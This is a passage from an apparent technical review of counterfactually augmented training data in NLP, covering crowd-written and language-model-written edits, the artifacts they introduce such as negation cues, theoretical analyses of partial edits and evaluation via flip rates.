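On the HateCheck test suite for hate speech, by contrast, CAD reduced BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8%, and BERT stopped flagging statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, which may have taught BERT to accept such statements. Training only on edits to identity words produced the most false alarms, more than training on a mixture of edits.

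### Where the studies differ

The main comparisons in the favourable studies used training sets of equal size, so CAD's advantage there did not come from having more data. Whether revisions were added to the original examples or replaced some of them does help explain some other results. Huang and colleagues found a benefit when they added revisions to the seeds. When Kaushik and colleagues added 1,707 revised film reviews to 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy stayed at 93.2% on original reviews and rose from 88.3% to 93.9% on revised ones.

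The equal-size comparisons differ in other ways. The table includes the yes/no questions of Khashabi and colleagues, who found that edits helped mainly when they cost less than new questions.

| Task | Models | Revisions as share of CAD | Result against equally many originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Five, including BERT | 50% | Better in 14 of 15 tests on other sources |
| Sexism | Linear, BERT | 25% | Better on another source |
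| Hate speech | Linear, BERT | 50% | Better on another source |
| NLI | RoBERTa | 80% | No better on another source |
| Yes/no questions | RoBERTa | about 74% | No different on two of three tests |

RoBERTa may have had less room to improve because it is a stronger model than BERT, although BERT's gains on the balanced film-review tests were not consistently smaller than those of simpler classifiers. Testing RoBERTa on the film reviews would have separated the effect of the model from that of the task, but neither Kaushik's team nor Huang's did this.

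The share of revisions is a more promising explanation. In the film-review experiment, CAD contained half as many independent examples as the ordinary data, but in the NLI experiment it contained only a fifth as many. When Sen and colleagues varied the share of revisions in the training data for linear classifiers, accuracy on data from other sources rose until the share reached about half, then fell. An NLI set with one revision per seed might therefore have done better against ordinary data.

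The results also depend on the choice of test. Genre is a poor guide to the quality of a gift card, so a classifier that ignores it has an advantage on Amazon reviews. MultiNLI shares some of SNLI's shortcuts, so a model that has unlearned them gains less there. The choice of test can't be the whole explanation, because CAD gave no general advantage on the diagnostic items either, and several of those target known shortcuts. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed record mainly to a lack of variety in the edits.

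## Narrow edits and the artifacts they introduce

Kaushik and colleagues explained CAD with a linear model that has a single causal feature, so every edit in it changes everything relevant to the label. Real editors change one or two of the many words they could have changed. Joshi and He extended the analysis to partial edits and found that these edits can make a model perform worse than no edits at all.

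### What a partial edit teaches

Suppose a premise describes a lady with her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can turn this hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on just these two hypotheses can only learn to tell them apart by the verb, since every other word appears once with each label. If another worker changed "two" to "three" instead, the classifier would get that version wrong, though a model trained on ordinary examples might have learned that numbers matter.

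In Joshi and He's model, the label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features *x*ᵣ vary randomly around a mean of *yμ*ᵣ, and the spurious features *x*ₛ around a mean of *yμ*ₛ. Both predict the label in the training data, so a linear regression gives weight to both. An ideal edit flips the label and subtracts 2*yμ*ᵣ from the robust features, which shifts their mean to that of the opposite label. It leaves the spurious features unchanged. When the edited examples are added to the originals, the spurious features no longer predict the label, so the regression gives them zero weight and recovers the ideal classifier, which uses only robust features.

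If editors change only some of the robust features, *x*ᵣ₁, the others, *x*ᵣ₂, stay the same when the label flips, just as the spurious features do. The regression therefore gives zero weight to both *x*ᵣ₂ and the spurious features.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 states when this loss outweighs the benefit of ignoring spurious features. It defines a classifier's error ℓ as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal classifier's, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. If all variances are 1 and *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₛ both have length 1, then

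ℓ(partial edits) > ℓ(no edits) if ‖*μ*ᵣ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

Because ‖*μ*ᵣ‖² is 1, *q* = ‖*μ*ᵣ₁‖² is the share of the robust signal that the editors change. Partial edits do more harm than good if they change less than about 77% of that signal.

However, the published proof mistakenly omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which arises because both depend on the label. Including it changes the error after partial edits to (1 − *q*) ÷ (2 + 2*q*) and lowers the threshold from 0.767 to 0.5. The error without edits is 0.17 either way.

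| Share of robust signal edited | Error, published formula | Error, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The qualitative conclusion still holds, but editors can omit more than the proposition suggests. The threshold also depends on the test data. If the spurious features pointed to the wrong label at test time instead of being unrelated to it, ordinary training would do much worse, and partial edits would be harmful only when the edited share was below one eighth. Incomplete editing is therefore riskier when the shortcuts it removes did little harm.

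### Training on one kind of edit

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' edits to SNLI and BoolQ into six types. Some edits add or remove a negation, change a quantity ("many children" to "three children"), or replace single words with others of the same part of speech ("swimming" to "running"). Others insert words, delete words, or replace a short phrase ("saw" to "had just met"). The SNLI data contain 2,760 examples of phrase replacement but only 200 of negation, and the BoolQ data contain only 44 deletions.

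They then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI seed examples and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on each type separately. They trained the baseline model on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. Each cell gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training data | Word tests | Insertion tests | Phrase tests | Quantity tests | Negation tests | Deletion tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
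| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on the type of edit they had seen and usually did worse than the baseline on other types. The largest loss was 14.3 points, when the model trained on insertions was tested on negation edits. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include changes similar to those in other categories.

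Further experiments in the paper's appendix weaken this result. When Joshi and He drew five different samples of training data, models trained on word or phrase replacements beat the baseline on average for every edit type absent from their training data. Only training on insertions still hurt performance, and its loss on negation edits shrank to 9 points, on a test set of just 80 items. In another experiment, where edits made up only 10% of 7,000 training examples, the insertion-trained model matched the baseline on negation edits, at 77.3%.

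Narrow edits mostly helped on BoolQ, where 683 edits of one type replaced some of the 9,427 training questions. Training with word replacements raised accuracy on quantity edits from 61.0% to 70.8% and on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%. Training with negation edits lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points. Edits of one type can displace other evidence, but the harm is clear mainly for insertions in small training sets where edits make up half the data.

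### More variety, more data and a stronger model

If narrowness is the problem, a wider range of edits should help even without more examples. Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples, started with only insertions, and added one edit type at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added types. This result probably exaggerates the benefit of variety, because insertions had transferred worst and each added type replaced some of them.

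Collecting more edits of the usual kind did not have the same effect. On MultiNLI, CAD beat an equal amount of ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples, and the ordinary data did better beyond that. On yes/no questions, CAD matched ordinary data at around 1,000 examples, but accuracy on questions from another source then fell as the researchers added more CAD. They suggest that each new ordinary example may bring a new kind of evidence, whereas workers keep making the same kinds of edit. This also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found no advantage for CAD in their 8,300-example SNLI comparison.

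The choice of model also mattered. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on CAD and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% without. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa's more extensive pre-training already lets it learn from the rare but varied evidence in ordinary examples, so the edits add less. But the model can't fully explain why CAD did better on reviews than on NLI, because BERT improved on every other source in the film-review experiment and barely improved here.

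### Negation and word overlap

Editors who reuse the same few edits also create new artifacts. Among SNLI seed examples whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't", contradiction was already the most common label, and Joshi and He found that its share was even larger in the CAD. A worker who needs a contradiction can make a minimal edit by inserting a single negation.

Models trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) relied more on negation as a sign of contradiction. On MultiNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with CAD and 63.3% with ordinary data. On the test set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, accuracy was 49.6% with CAD and 57.5% with ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar drop on that test set and suspected the same cause.

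The other artifact concerns word overlap. A model can guess entailment whenever at least 90% of a hypothesis's words also occur in its premise, but this shortcut fails for pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Minimal edits keep most words in place, and CAD strengthened the association between high overlap and entailment. It is unclear whether this affected the models. On HANS, a test set built to expose the overlap shortcut, models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on non-entailment pairs. The baseline score was already so low that further harm would hardly have shown.

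Crowd workers also tended to insert certain words. Kaushik and colleagues list "something" and "person" among the most frequent insertions when workers rewrote a premise to make a pair neutral, and "alone" when they turned a neutral pair into a contradiction. Replacing a specific word with a vague one is an easy way to leave a hypothesis undecided, so vague words could become a clue to the neutral label.

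### Recognising and counting the revisions

If a model could tell revised texts from originals, it could keep using its old shortcuts. For example, it could treat "horror" as a negative sign in original reviews and a positive sign in revised ones, where the association is reversed. To check for this, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the revisions. BERT classified 77.3% of film reviews correctly and the linear model 67.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

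For NLI, two-thirds of the items were revisions, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. BERT scored about the same, with 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, which means it could barely tell revisions from originals. The revised reviews are therefore much easier to recognise than the revised NLI pairs. Since CAD still worked better on reviews, recognisable revisions can't be the main reason for the poor NLI results.

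Repetition is a more plausible cause. Huang and colleagues counted 4,800 distinct words in the SNLI CAD and 6,200 in ordinary data of the same size. The CAD also had about 70% as many distinct sequences of two, three or four words as the ordinary data. But these counts measure the variety of the whole text, not of the edits. A dataset could have few distinct word sequences and still include edits of every type, and according to Joshi and He, the variety of edits matters more.

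### When local edits remove an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature predicts the label. With two labels, each should have a probability of 50% given any one word. They model the bias in a dataset as selective rejection, in which a writer who thinks of an example with feature *i* but the "wrong" label discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. The feature then occurs with its favoured label in 1 ÷ (2 − *r*) of cases. For example, if writers discard half of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", two-thirds of the remaining reviews with that word are positive.

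This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, but the ability to detect the bias does. If *p* is the observed share among *n* occurrences of the word, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25 ÷ *n*)

With a strict cutoff of *z* = 5, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if it appears with one label at least 75% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is 52.5%. On SNLI, with the formula adjusted for three labels, the test flagged many more words than earlier studies had found, including "for" and "to" in neutral pairs and "near" in entailments. These mild associations still influenced a fine-tuned model. When the researchers gave it a single word with no context, its confidence in a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated.

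Whether edits remove an artifact also depends on the edit sensitivity *s*, which is the probability that the label changes when an edited text contains the feature, and on *e*, the probability that the edit added the feature. If these are independent, the edited items are free of the artifact only if *r* = 0, *e* = 1 or *s* = ½. The first condition means there was no bias to remove. The second would require editors to add every word wherever it was missing, which is unrealistic for language, so the remaining option is to change the label in half of the edits.

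Suppose 90% of horror reviews are negative and editors leave the word "horror" alone. The share of negative reviews among the edited ones is then 0.9 − 0.8*s*:

| Share of labels changed | Negative among edited reviews | Negative among originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| ½ | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

When half of the edits change the label, the edited items are balanced on their own, which suits a separate test set. Training data that combine each original with one edited version are balanced only if every edit changes the label.

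The experts' edits from 2020 fit the theory. In BoolQ, the median sensitivity across words was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable association with a label, although the test could have missed weak associations because there were only 339 edited questions. In the IMDb reviews, the sensitivity was 1, which explains why editing did not weaken the associations between words and labels.

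Gardner and colleagues concede that human editors can't meet the independence assumption. Someone who inserts "not" usually does so to change the label. Such edits can create an artifact in data that had none, which is how CAD strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They advise monitoring sensitivity and word associations during editing.

### Must every word be uninformative?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with an invented grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence consists of a dish, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective, in that order. If the reviewers love pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review. This is a classic spurious association, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change its verdict.

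A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose reviewers use negation half the time, so that "is delicious" is as common as "isn't disappointing" in positive reviews, and "is disappointing" is as common as "isn't delicious" in negative ones. "Delicious" then appears equally often with both labels, and a statistical test would find no association. Yet swapping "delicious" for "disappointing" reverses the label of any of these sentences.

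Eisenstein also shows that a perfectly balanced dataset is unlikely. Unless negation is exactly as common as its absence in both positive and negative reviews, either the verb phrase or the adjective will predict the label, even if nobody is biased. He recommends focusing on features that predict the label but should not affect it, such as the names of a film's actors, and argues that identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

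Negation remains an awkward case, as Eisenstein acknowledges. "Isn't" affects the label just as directly as "delicious" does, so neither definition explains why a model should learn an association with one and not the other. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from those that are often necessary for determining it but not sufficient alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A model has to learn how such a feature combines with others rather than ignore it. The same applies to the example of the children eating pizza, where neither number predicts the label by itself and the evidence is the mismatch between "three" in the hypothesis and "two" in the premise.

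### Recent edits that miss their target

Language models now write many of the edits, and they often leave the gold label unchanged. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label edits by five Qwen and Llama models, with 45 edits for each combination of model, editing method and dataset. The annotators judged that the label had changed in 42 to 73% of edits to film-review sentences and 62 to 87% of edits to news items. The figure for SNLI was 100% throughout, which is hard to trust because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even the best automatic judge differed from the human results by an average of 22.8 percentage points. Many failed edits changed some of the evidence, but not enough to support a different label.

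Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, found the same weakness in six languages. In English, 87 to 92% of edits meant to change a sentence's topic changed a classifier's answer, but edits in this task often left the true topic unchanged. The models making the edits returned the input untouched in 6.7% of topic edits and 2.1% of NLI edits. Like the crowd workers, they also tended to insert a "not", which frequently failed to produce the intended label. Their edits in English, German and Spanish were very similar, so working in several languages probably adds less variety than the number of languages suggests.

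Asking a model repeatedly doesn't guarantee varied edits. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled several edits of each text and had to remove duplicates because the models often repeated an edit. While testing *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues saw older methods change only some mentions of a person or thing, which left the classifier's answer the same.

Negation is hard to edit cleanly even when the aim is to preserve the label. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had a language model add or remove negation in Amazon reviews without changing the opinion, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two checks by language models accepted 58% of these edits, compared with 93% of edits that changed a person's gender in a biography. When language models reread the accepted negation edits, they flagged 12 to 22% as broken or as having changed the opinion, its strength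 or a fact.

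## Counterfactuals written by language models, 2021 to 2026

Gardner and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a program that can reliably change a text's gold label must usually be able to do the task already. Later work found two ways around this problem. The model that writes the edits can be much stronger than the model that learns from them. It can also discard doubtful edits, because it only has to be right about the ones it keeps.

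In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much a language model's skill at a task limits the usefulness of its edits. They had GPT-3.5 edit small training sets, then trained BERT and a similar model on the results. GPT-3.5 classified sentiment with about 93% accuracy, and its edits raised the smaller models' accuracy by about 11 points. On a dataset that required choosing among 42 possible relations between two things named in a sentence, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of only 22%, and its edits lowered the smaller models' score by about 4 points.

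This is a correlation across datasets that differ in many ways, but the errors that Li and colleagues found by hand support it. For example, GPT-3.5 changed a flight that "departs from" an airport into one that "arrives at" it. The edit made sense, but the new label reversed the relation, making the flight the destination.

### From control codes to preference training

The earliest of these systems, Polyjuice and Tailor, do not aim at a particular label, so people had to label their output. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues built in 2021, takes a sentence and a control code, such as "negation" or "delete", that sets the kind of change. Tailor, which Alexis Ross and colleagues published in 2022, uses codes for changes in meaning, and the user has to specify the change. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in *DISCO* that both systems need retraining for every new kind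 of change.

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) directly generates edits to match a chosen label. Its program blanks out the words that most influence a classifier's answer, and T5, a language model pre-trained to fill gaps, replaces them. T5 learns to do this by restoring the missing words in ordinary examples, each with its correct label written in front. To make an edit, the program writes a different label there. T5 could restore the original words from the context alone, so the training also penalises it for producing them after a wrong label.

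*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses the same gap-filling but selects the words to blank out differently. Its classifier has to base its answer on a fixed share of the text, such as 30% or 50%, and the program blanks out those words. Blanking out a larger share makes it easier to reverse a review's sentiment but leaves less of the original.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, abandoned minimal edits. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. To reverse a review's sentiment, the model trained on the opposite sentiment writes a new text that must contain the original's main concepts, such as "plot devices". In one case, "can't wait to buy it for PS2" became "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". Reviews generated without the required concepts were less useful for training on nearly every test.

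By 2023, researchers could ask a chatbot for an edit. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* compares a direct request with a two-step one, in which the model lists the words responsible for the label and then changes as few of them as possible. On film reviews, GPT-4o's direct edits changed a classifier's answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for its two-step edits. The direct edits also changed more of the text, with an edit distance of 0.56 compared with 0.39 for the two-step edits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

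*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that gives the editing model feedback after each failed attempt and stops at the first success. The feedback may be, for example, the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. When a small model edited SNLI premises, fewer than 30% of its first attempts changed the classifier's answer. Repeated attempts without feedback raised this to 50.8%. Feedback that named randomly chosen words raised it to 67.2%, more than any informative feedback did, so the content of the feedback may matter less than the prompt to try something else.

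MACRO, which Wang and colleagues also published in 2026, trains the editing model instead of correcting it afterwards. The model writes several versions of a text, and each gets a score:

score = *w*₁ × flip + *w*₂ × margin + *w*₃ × (1 − *d* ÷ length)

"Flip" is 1 if the model's own answer changes to the target label and 0 otherwise. "Margin" measures how far the edit moved the model towards that change, *d* is the size of the edit, and the *w* terms are weights. Training then makes the highest-scoring version more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. Across four models and seven languages, this training increased successful edits by an average of 12.6% over step-by-step prompting, without making the edits larger.

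### One edit, step by step

DISCO is one such pipeline. In an invented example, it starts with the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "The man is performing for an audience". The gold label is neutral, because the man could be rehearsing, and the goal is to edit the example so that the label becomes entailment.

1. **Select a span.** A parser splits the premise into phrases. The program can't know which phrase will change the label, so it tries each in turn, including "on a stage".
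2. **Rewrite it.** GPT-3 sees the text on both sides of the gap and a statement that the hypothesis is true. It writes "in front of a cheering crowd".
3. **Remove obvious faults.** Simple rules discard text copied from the instructions. They also discard edits that rely on negation or heavy word overlap, the artifacts that crowd workers had strengthened.
4. **Check the label.** A separate NLI classifier, the "teacher", gives the probability of entailment before and after the edit. If it rises from 0.12 to 0.94, the shift is 0.82 and the program keeps the edit. "In a park" would hardly raise it, so the program would discard that version.

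DISCO limits the size of an edit by replacing only one phrase at a time, and it has no separate test of fluency. Other studies measure edit size by counting changes, and fluency by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) ÷ number of tokens)

Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to a language model. In the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet are here" had a log-probability of −24.9 over seven words, which gives a perplexity of about 35. The ungrammatical version with "is" has a perplexity of about 38, so the error raises perplexity only slightly.

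Bad writing can also score well on perplexity, where lower is better. When CREST blanked out and refilled half the words in film reviews, its edits had a perplexity of 50.7, compared with 72.9 for human edits and 66.5 for the original reviews. Yet human readers rated the naturalness of CREST's edits at 3.4 out of 5 and that of human edits at 4.4. Another CREST edit changed physicists playing badminton into "the physic nerves of Symitton".

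### What a flip rate measures

The flip rate is the share of edits that change the label, but its meaning depends on who or what assigns the label. For DISCO, three people labeled each of 510 edits, and their majority vote matched the target label for 83.1% of machine edits and 82.6% of human edits. Most other studies use a classifier to assign the label, and some use the same classifier they used to choose the words to edit.

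The genre classifier from the beginning labels "a tedious horror film" negative because of "horror". A program that looks for the most influential word would therefore replace "horror" and write "a tedious romantic film". The classifier labels this positive, so the edit counts as a flip. The program could reach a flip rate of 100% without reversing the sentiment of any review. It would also reject the correct edit, "a gripping horror film", because the classifier still labels it negative. Training on the accepted edits would teach a new model to label tedious romantic films positive, which strengthens the shortcut that the edits were supposed to remove.

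Wen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by editing only examples that their classifier had labeled correctly. But the genre classifier is right about 90% of the original reviews, so most of them would pass that check. In Wen and colleagues' data, the words their classifier selected overlapped only partly with the words people had highlighted as reasons for the label (an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect).

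Treviso and colleagues used a separate classifier to evaluate the counterfactuals. Its results can be compared with ratings from two people, who rated 50 texts for each task on how clearly each text fit its new label.

| Edits | Film reviews, classifier | Film reviews, people | NLI, classifier | NLI, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.4% | 4.60 of 5 | 93.9% | 4.89 of 5 |
| CREST, half the words blanked | 93.2% | 4.06 of 5 | 81.2% | 4.89 of 5 |

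The classifier found no difference on reviews, where people preferred the human edits, and a large difference on NLI, where people found none.

With each extra attempt, iFlip is more likely to find an edit that makes the classifier wrong without changing the gold label, as in a search for adversarial examples.

None of this matters if the aim is to explain a model's decision. Wang and colleagues designed MACRO for that purpose, so the same model writes and judges the edit. They distinguish changing a model's prediction from changing the true label. Counterfactuals used as training data or test items need to change the true label.

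### Training on machine-written edits

A high flip rate doesn't guarantee useful training data. On film reviews, six versions of iFlip with a single kind of feedback all had flip rates between 96% and 98%. Classifiers trained on their output scored from 71.1% to 90.9% on the reviews that crowd workers had revised, compared with 91.3% after training on human edits. On NLI, classifiers trained on the output of any version that edited premises were slightly less accurate than those trained without edits, on both original and revised items. Human edits of premises raised accuracy on revised items from 33.4% to 50.9%.

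DISCO did better on NLI. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 100,000 SNLI examples plus DISCO's edits. The table gives accuracy on the hard part of MultiNLI and on QNLI, a dataset made from reading-comprehension questions. The last column gives the share of human-edited SNLI pairs for which the model labeled both items correctly.

| Training data | Examples | MultiNLI, hard | QNLI | Both right |
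|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 100,000 | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| With human edits | 108,330 | 79.0% | 72.8% | 63.6% |
| With Tailor's edits | 192,457 | 64.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% |
| With DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5% | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| DISCO only | 75,000 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 66.5% |

DISCO supplied about eight times as many new examples as the human editors, so its lead over them doesn't show that a machine edit is more useful than a human one. Quantity can't be the only factor, though, because 75,000 DISCO examples beat 100,000 ordinary ones, and Tailor's much larger addition made results worse. Some of the benefit may come from Chen and colleagues' choice to start from SNLI items that are ambiguous for models, which earlier research had linked to more robust models.

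Howard and colleagues compared equal amounts of human-edited and model-edited data, using film-review sentences. Classifiers trained with their looser model edits scored 94.8 to 94.9% on Yelp reviews, against 94.5% with human edits. Both kinds of training data gave about 91.9% on Amazon reviews. On tweets, classifiers scored 80.3% with human edits and at most 78.9% with the looser edits. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. In a check of 50 texts, only about half of the edits of one kind had changed the sentiment, but edits of that kind still helped as training data.

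In CREST, adding a few machine edits to the training data helped classifiers more than adding many. Treviso and colleagues trained the classifiers on IMDb reviews plus edited text, varied the amount of edited text as a percentage of the original data, and tested the classifiers on four other sources.

| Added edits | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 88.5% |
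| Human, 8% | 76.6% | 80.7% | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Machine, 4% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Machine, 8% | 76.6% | 80.2% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| Machine, 85% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 88.0% |

Accuracy with the 4% set was higher than with the human edits on all four sources, but by at most 1.1 points, and it typically varied by 0.6 to 1.5 points between runs. When the two sets were the same size, at 8%, the machine edits were never better than the human ones. The decline at 85% is also less clear than it looks, because when the researchers added all the edits, rather than only those that passed a classifier's check, accuracy on all four sources was about as high as with human edits.

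### Sexism and hate speech

Human editors kept a clearer advantage on harmful language. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data with edits by people, Polyjuice, ChatGPT or Flan-T5, an open model from Google. On hate speech from other sources, human edits gave the best results and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

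Two of the researchers then labeled 100 edits from each program for each task without seeing the originals. Overall, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not changed the label. ChatGPT failed least often, on 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. Flan-T5, for example, changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which left the sentence just as sexist.

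The comparison somewhat favours the human editors, because earlier researchers had already removed the invalid human edits, while nobody had checked the machine edits before training. The results therefore reflect the effect of checking as well as that of human writing. ChatGPT's edits came second on hate speech even though many had wrong labels, which suggests that they could be competitive after a human check.

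### Are model-written test items hard enough?

Wrong labels are a bigger problem in tests. Howard and colleagues did not use their edits as test items because so many had failed to change the sentiment. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* had no people to confirm that a label had changed, so it avoided the problem by asking models for harder versions of test items with the same label. The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on the original and edited items. The task in AG News is to identify the topic of a news article.

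| Items | IMDb | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 93.4% | 86.3% | 94.6% |
| Edited by Llama 2 13B | 84.8% | 48.6% | 93.5% |
| Edited by GPT-3.5 | 88.8% | 57.4% | 93.4% |
| Edited by GPT-4 | 92.7% | 73.0% | 94.0% |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 80.6% | 95.2% |

GPT-4o's versions of the reviews and news articles were easier than the originals. The weaker editors' versions produced lower scores, but they weren't necessarily better tests. Llama 2 may have changed the correct answer by accident, in which case DistilBERT's correct predictions were marked wrong. Hard items can't be distinguished from faulty ones without human labels.

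Even a valid set of this kind can't serve the main purpose of a contrast set. If the edits didn't change the genre, the genre classifier would pass every pair whose original it classified correctly.

Human-labeled edits can be hard for classifiers. According to figures quoted in the same study, Polyjuice's human-labeled edits lowered a classifier's accuracy on SNLI from 86.5% to 72.3%. Chen and colleagues paired hard SNLI items with GPT-3's edits and had three people label each edit. RoBERTa, trained on 100,000 SNLI examples, got both items right in 51.1% of these pairs, compared with 59.1% of pairs with edits by crowd workers.

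### When a rewrite changes the background

An edit can have the right label and still not be a counterfactual in the causal sense. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, and nobody else was shooting, Kennedy would have lived. But given that Kennedy died, if Oswald did not shoot him, someone else did. The first claim changes one event and keeps the background facts, while the second changes the background to make a plausible story without that event.

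Counterfactual reasoning in the causal sense takes three steps: infer the background from what actually happened, change the chosen event without changing its causes, and work out the consequences. With *A* for whether Oswald shoots, *B* for whether Kennedy lives, *C* for whether anyone else shoots and *T* for the text, the two questions are:

counterfactual: P(*T* if *A* were 0 | *A* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 0)

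associational: P(*T* | *A* = 0, *B* = 0)

Language models often answer counterfactual questions as if they were associational ones. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked what would have happened had he recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone "remained intact". Surgeons usually recommend physiotherapy when the bone is intact, but recommending it can't undo a fracture. Across 2,377 scenarios, leading models averaged 53.9%.

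In training data, this kind of error can bring back the shortcut. In the earlier example, 90% of the 500 horror reviews were negative, and reversing every verdict without changing the genre removed this skew. Suppose instead that a model also changes the genre to suit the new verdict, so that 90% of its positive rewrites are about romances and 90% of its negative ones are about horror films. The combined data then contain 900 negative and 100 positive horror reviews, so 90% of the horror reviews are still negative.

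The scenarios test stories about events, so scores on them don't measure error rates for edited reviews. Keeping edits small doesn't fully solve the problem. In the original story, the medical staff found everything in order, but in the expected answer they question the surgeon's decision. Changing only his recommendation would leave the original sentence about the staff in place. Reviews contain fewer such consequences, so an editor can usually leave the rest of the text unchanged. Gap-filling programs such as AutoCAD automatically keep every word they don't select. A chatbot can change any word, and in the study by Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT changed an average of 12 to 15 tokens per message, while people changed 2 to 7.

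## Training methods that use the pairing

Ordinary training shuffles all the examples, so a model usually processes a review and its revision far apart, as if they were unrelated. Several methods keep each pair together and add a term to the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

### Gradient supervision

A neural network represents a text as a list of numbers, *x*. Its gradient *g* is the direction in which a small change to *x* raises the output fastest. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that this direction should match the edit. If *x*₁ is a negative review and *x*₂ its positive revision, the gradient should point from *x*₁ towards *x*₂:

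gradient loss = 1 − (*g* · *d*) ÷ (|*g*| × |*d*|), where *d* = *x*₂ − *x*₁

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × gradient loss

The gradient loss is 0 if the two directions match and 1 if they are at right angles. The weight *λ* sets how much this loss contributes to the total loss.

Suppose two numbers describe each review, one for opinion and one for genre. A negative review of a horror film is (−1, −1) and its revision is (1, −1), so *d* is (2, 0). A positive output means the review is classified as positive.

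| Classifier's output | Original | Revision | Gradient | Gradient loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | −1 | −1 (wrong) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| 2 × opinion + genre | −3 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0.11 |
| Opinion | −1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.00 |

The second classifier gets both reviews right but still uses genre, and the gradient loss penalises it for that.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on the film reviews that crowd workers revised in 2019. The last two rows use the same reviews and revisions, so they differ only in the added loss.

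| Training | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6% | 55.3% | 78.6% | 61.0% | 82.8% |
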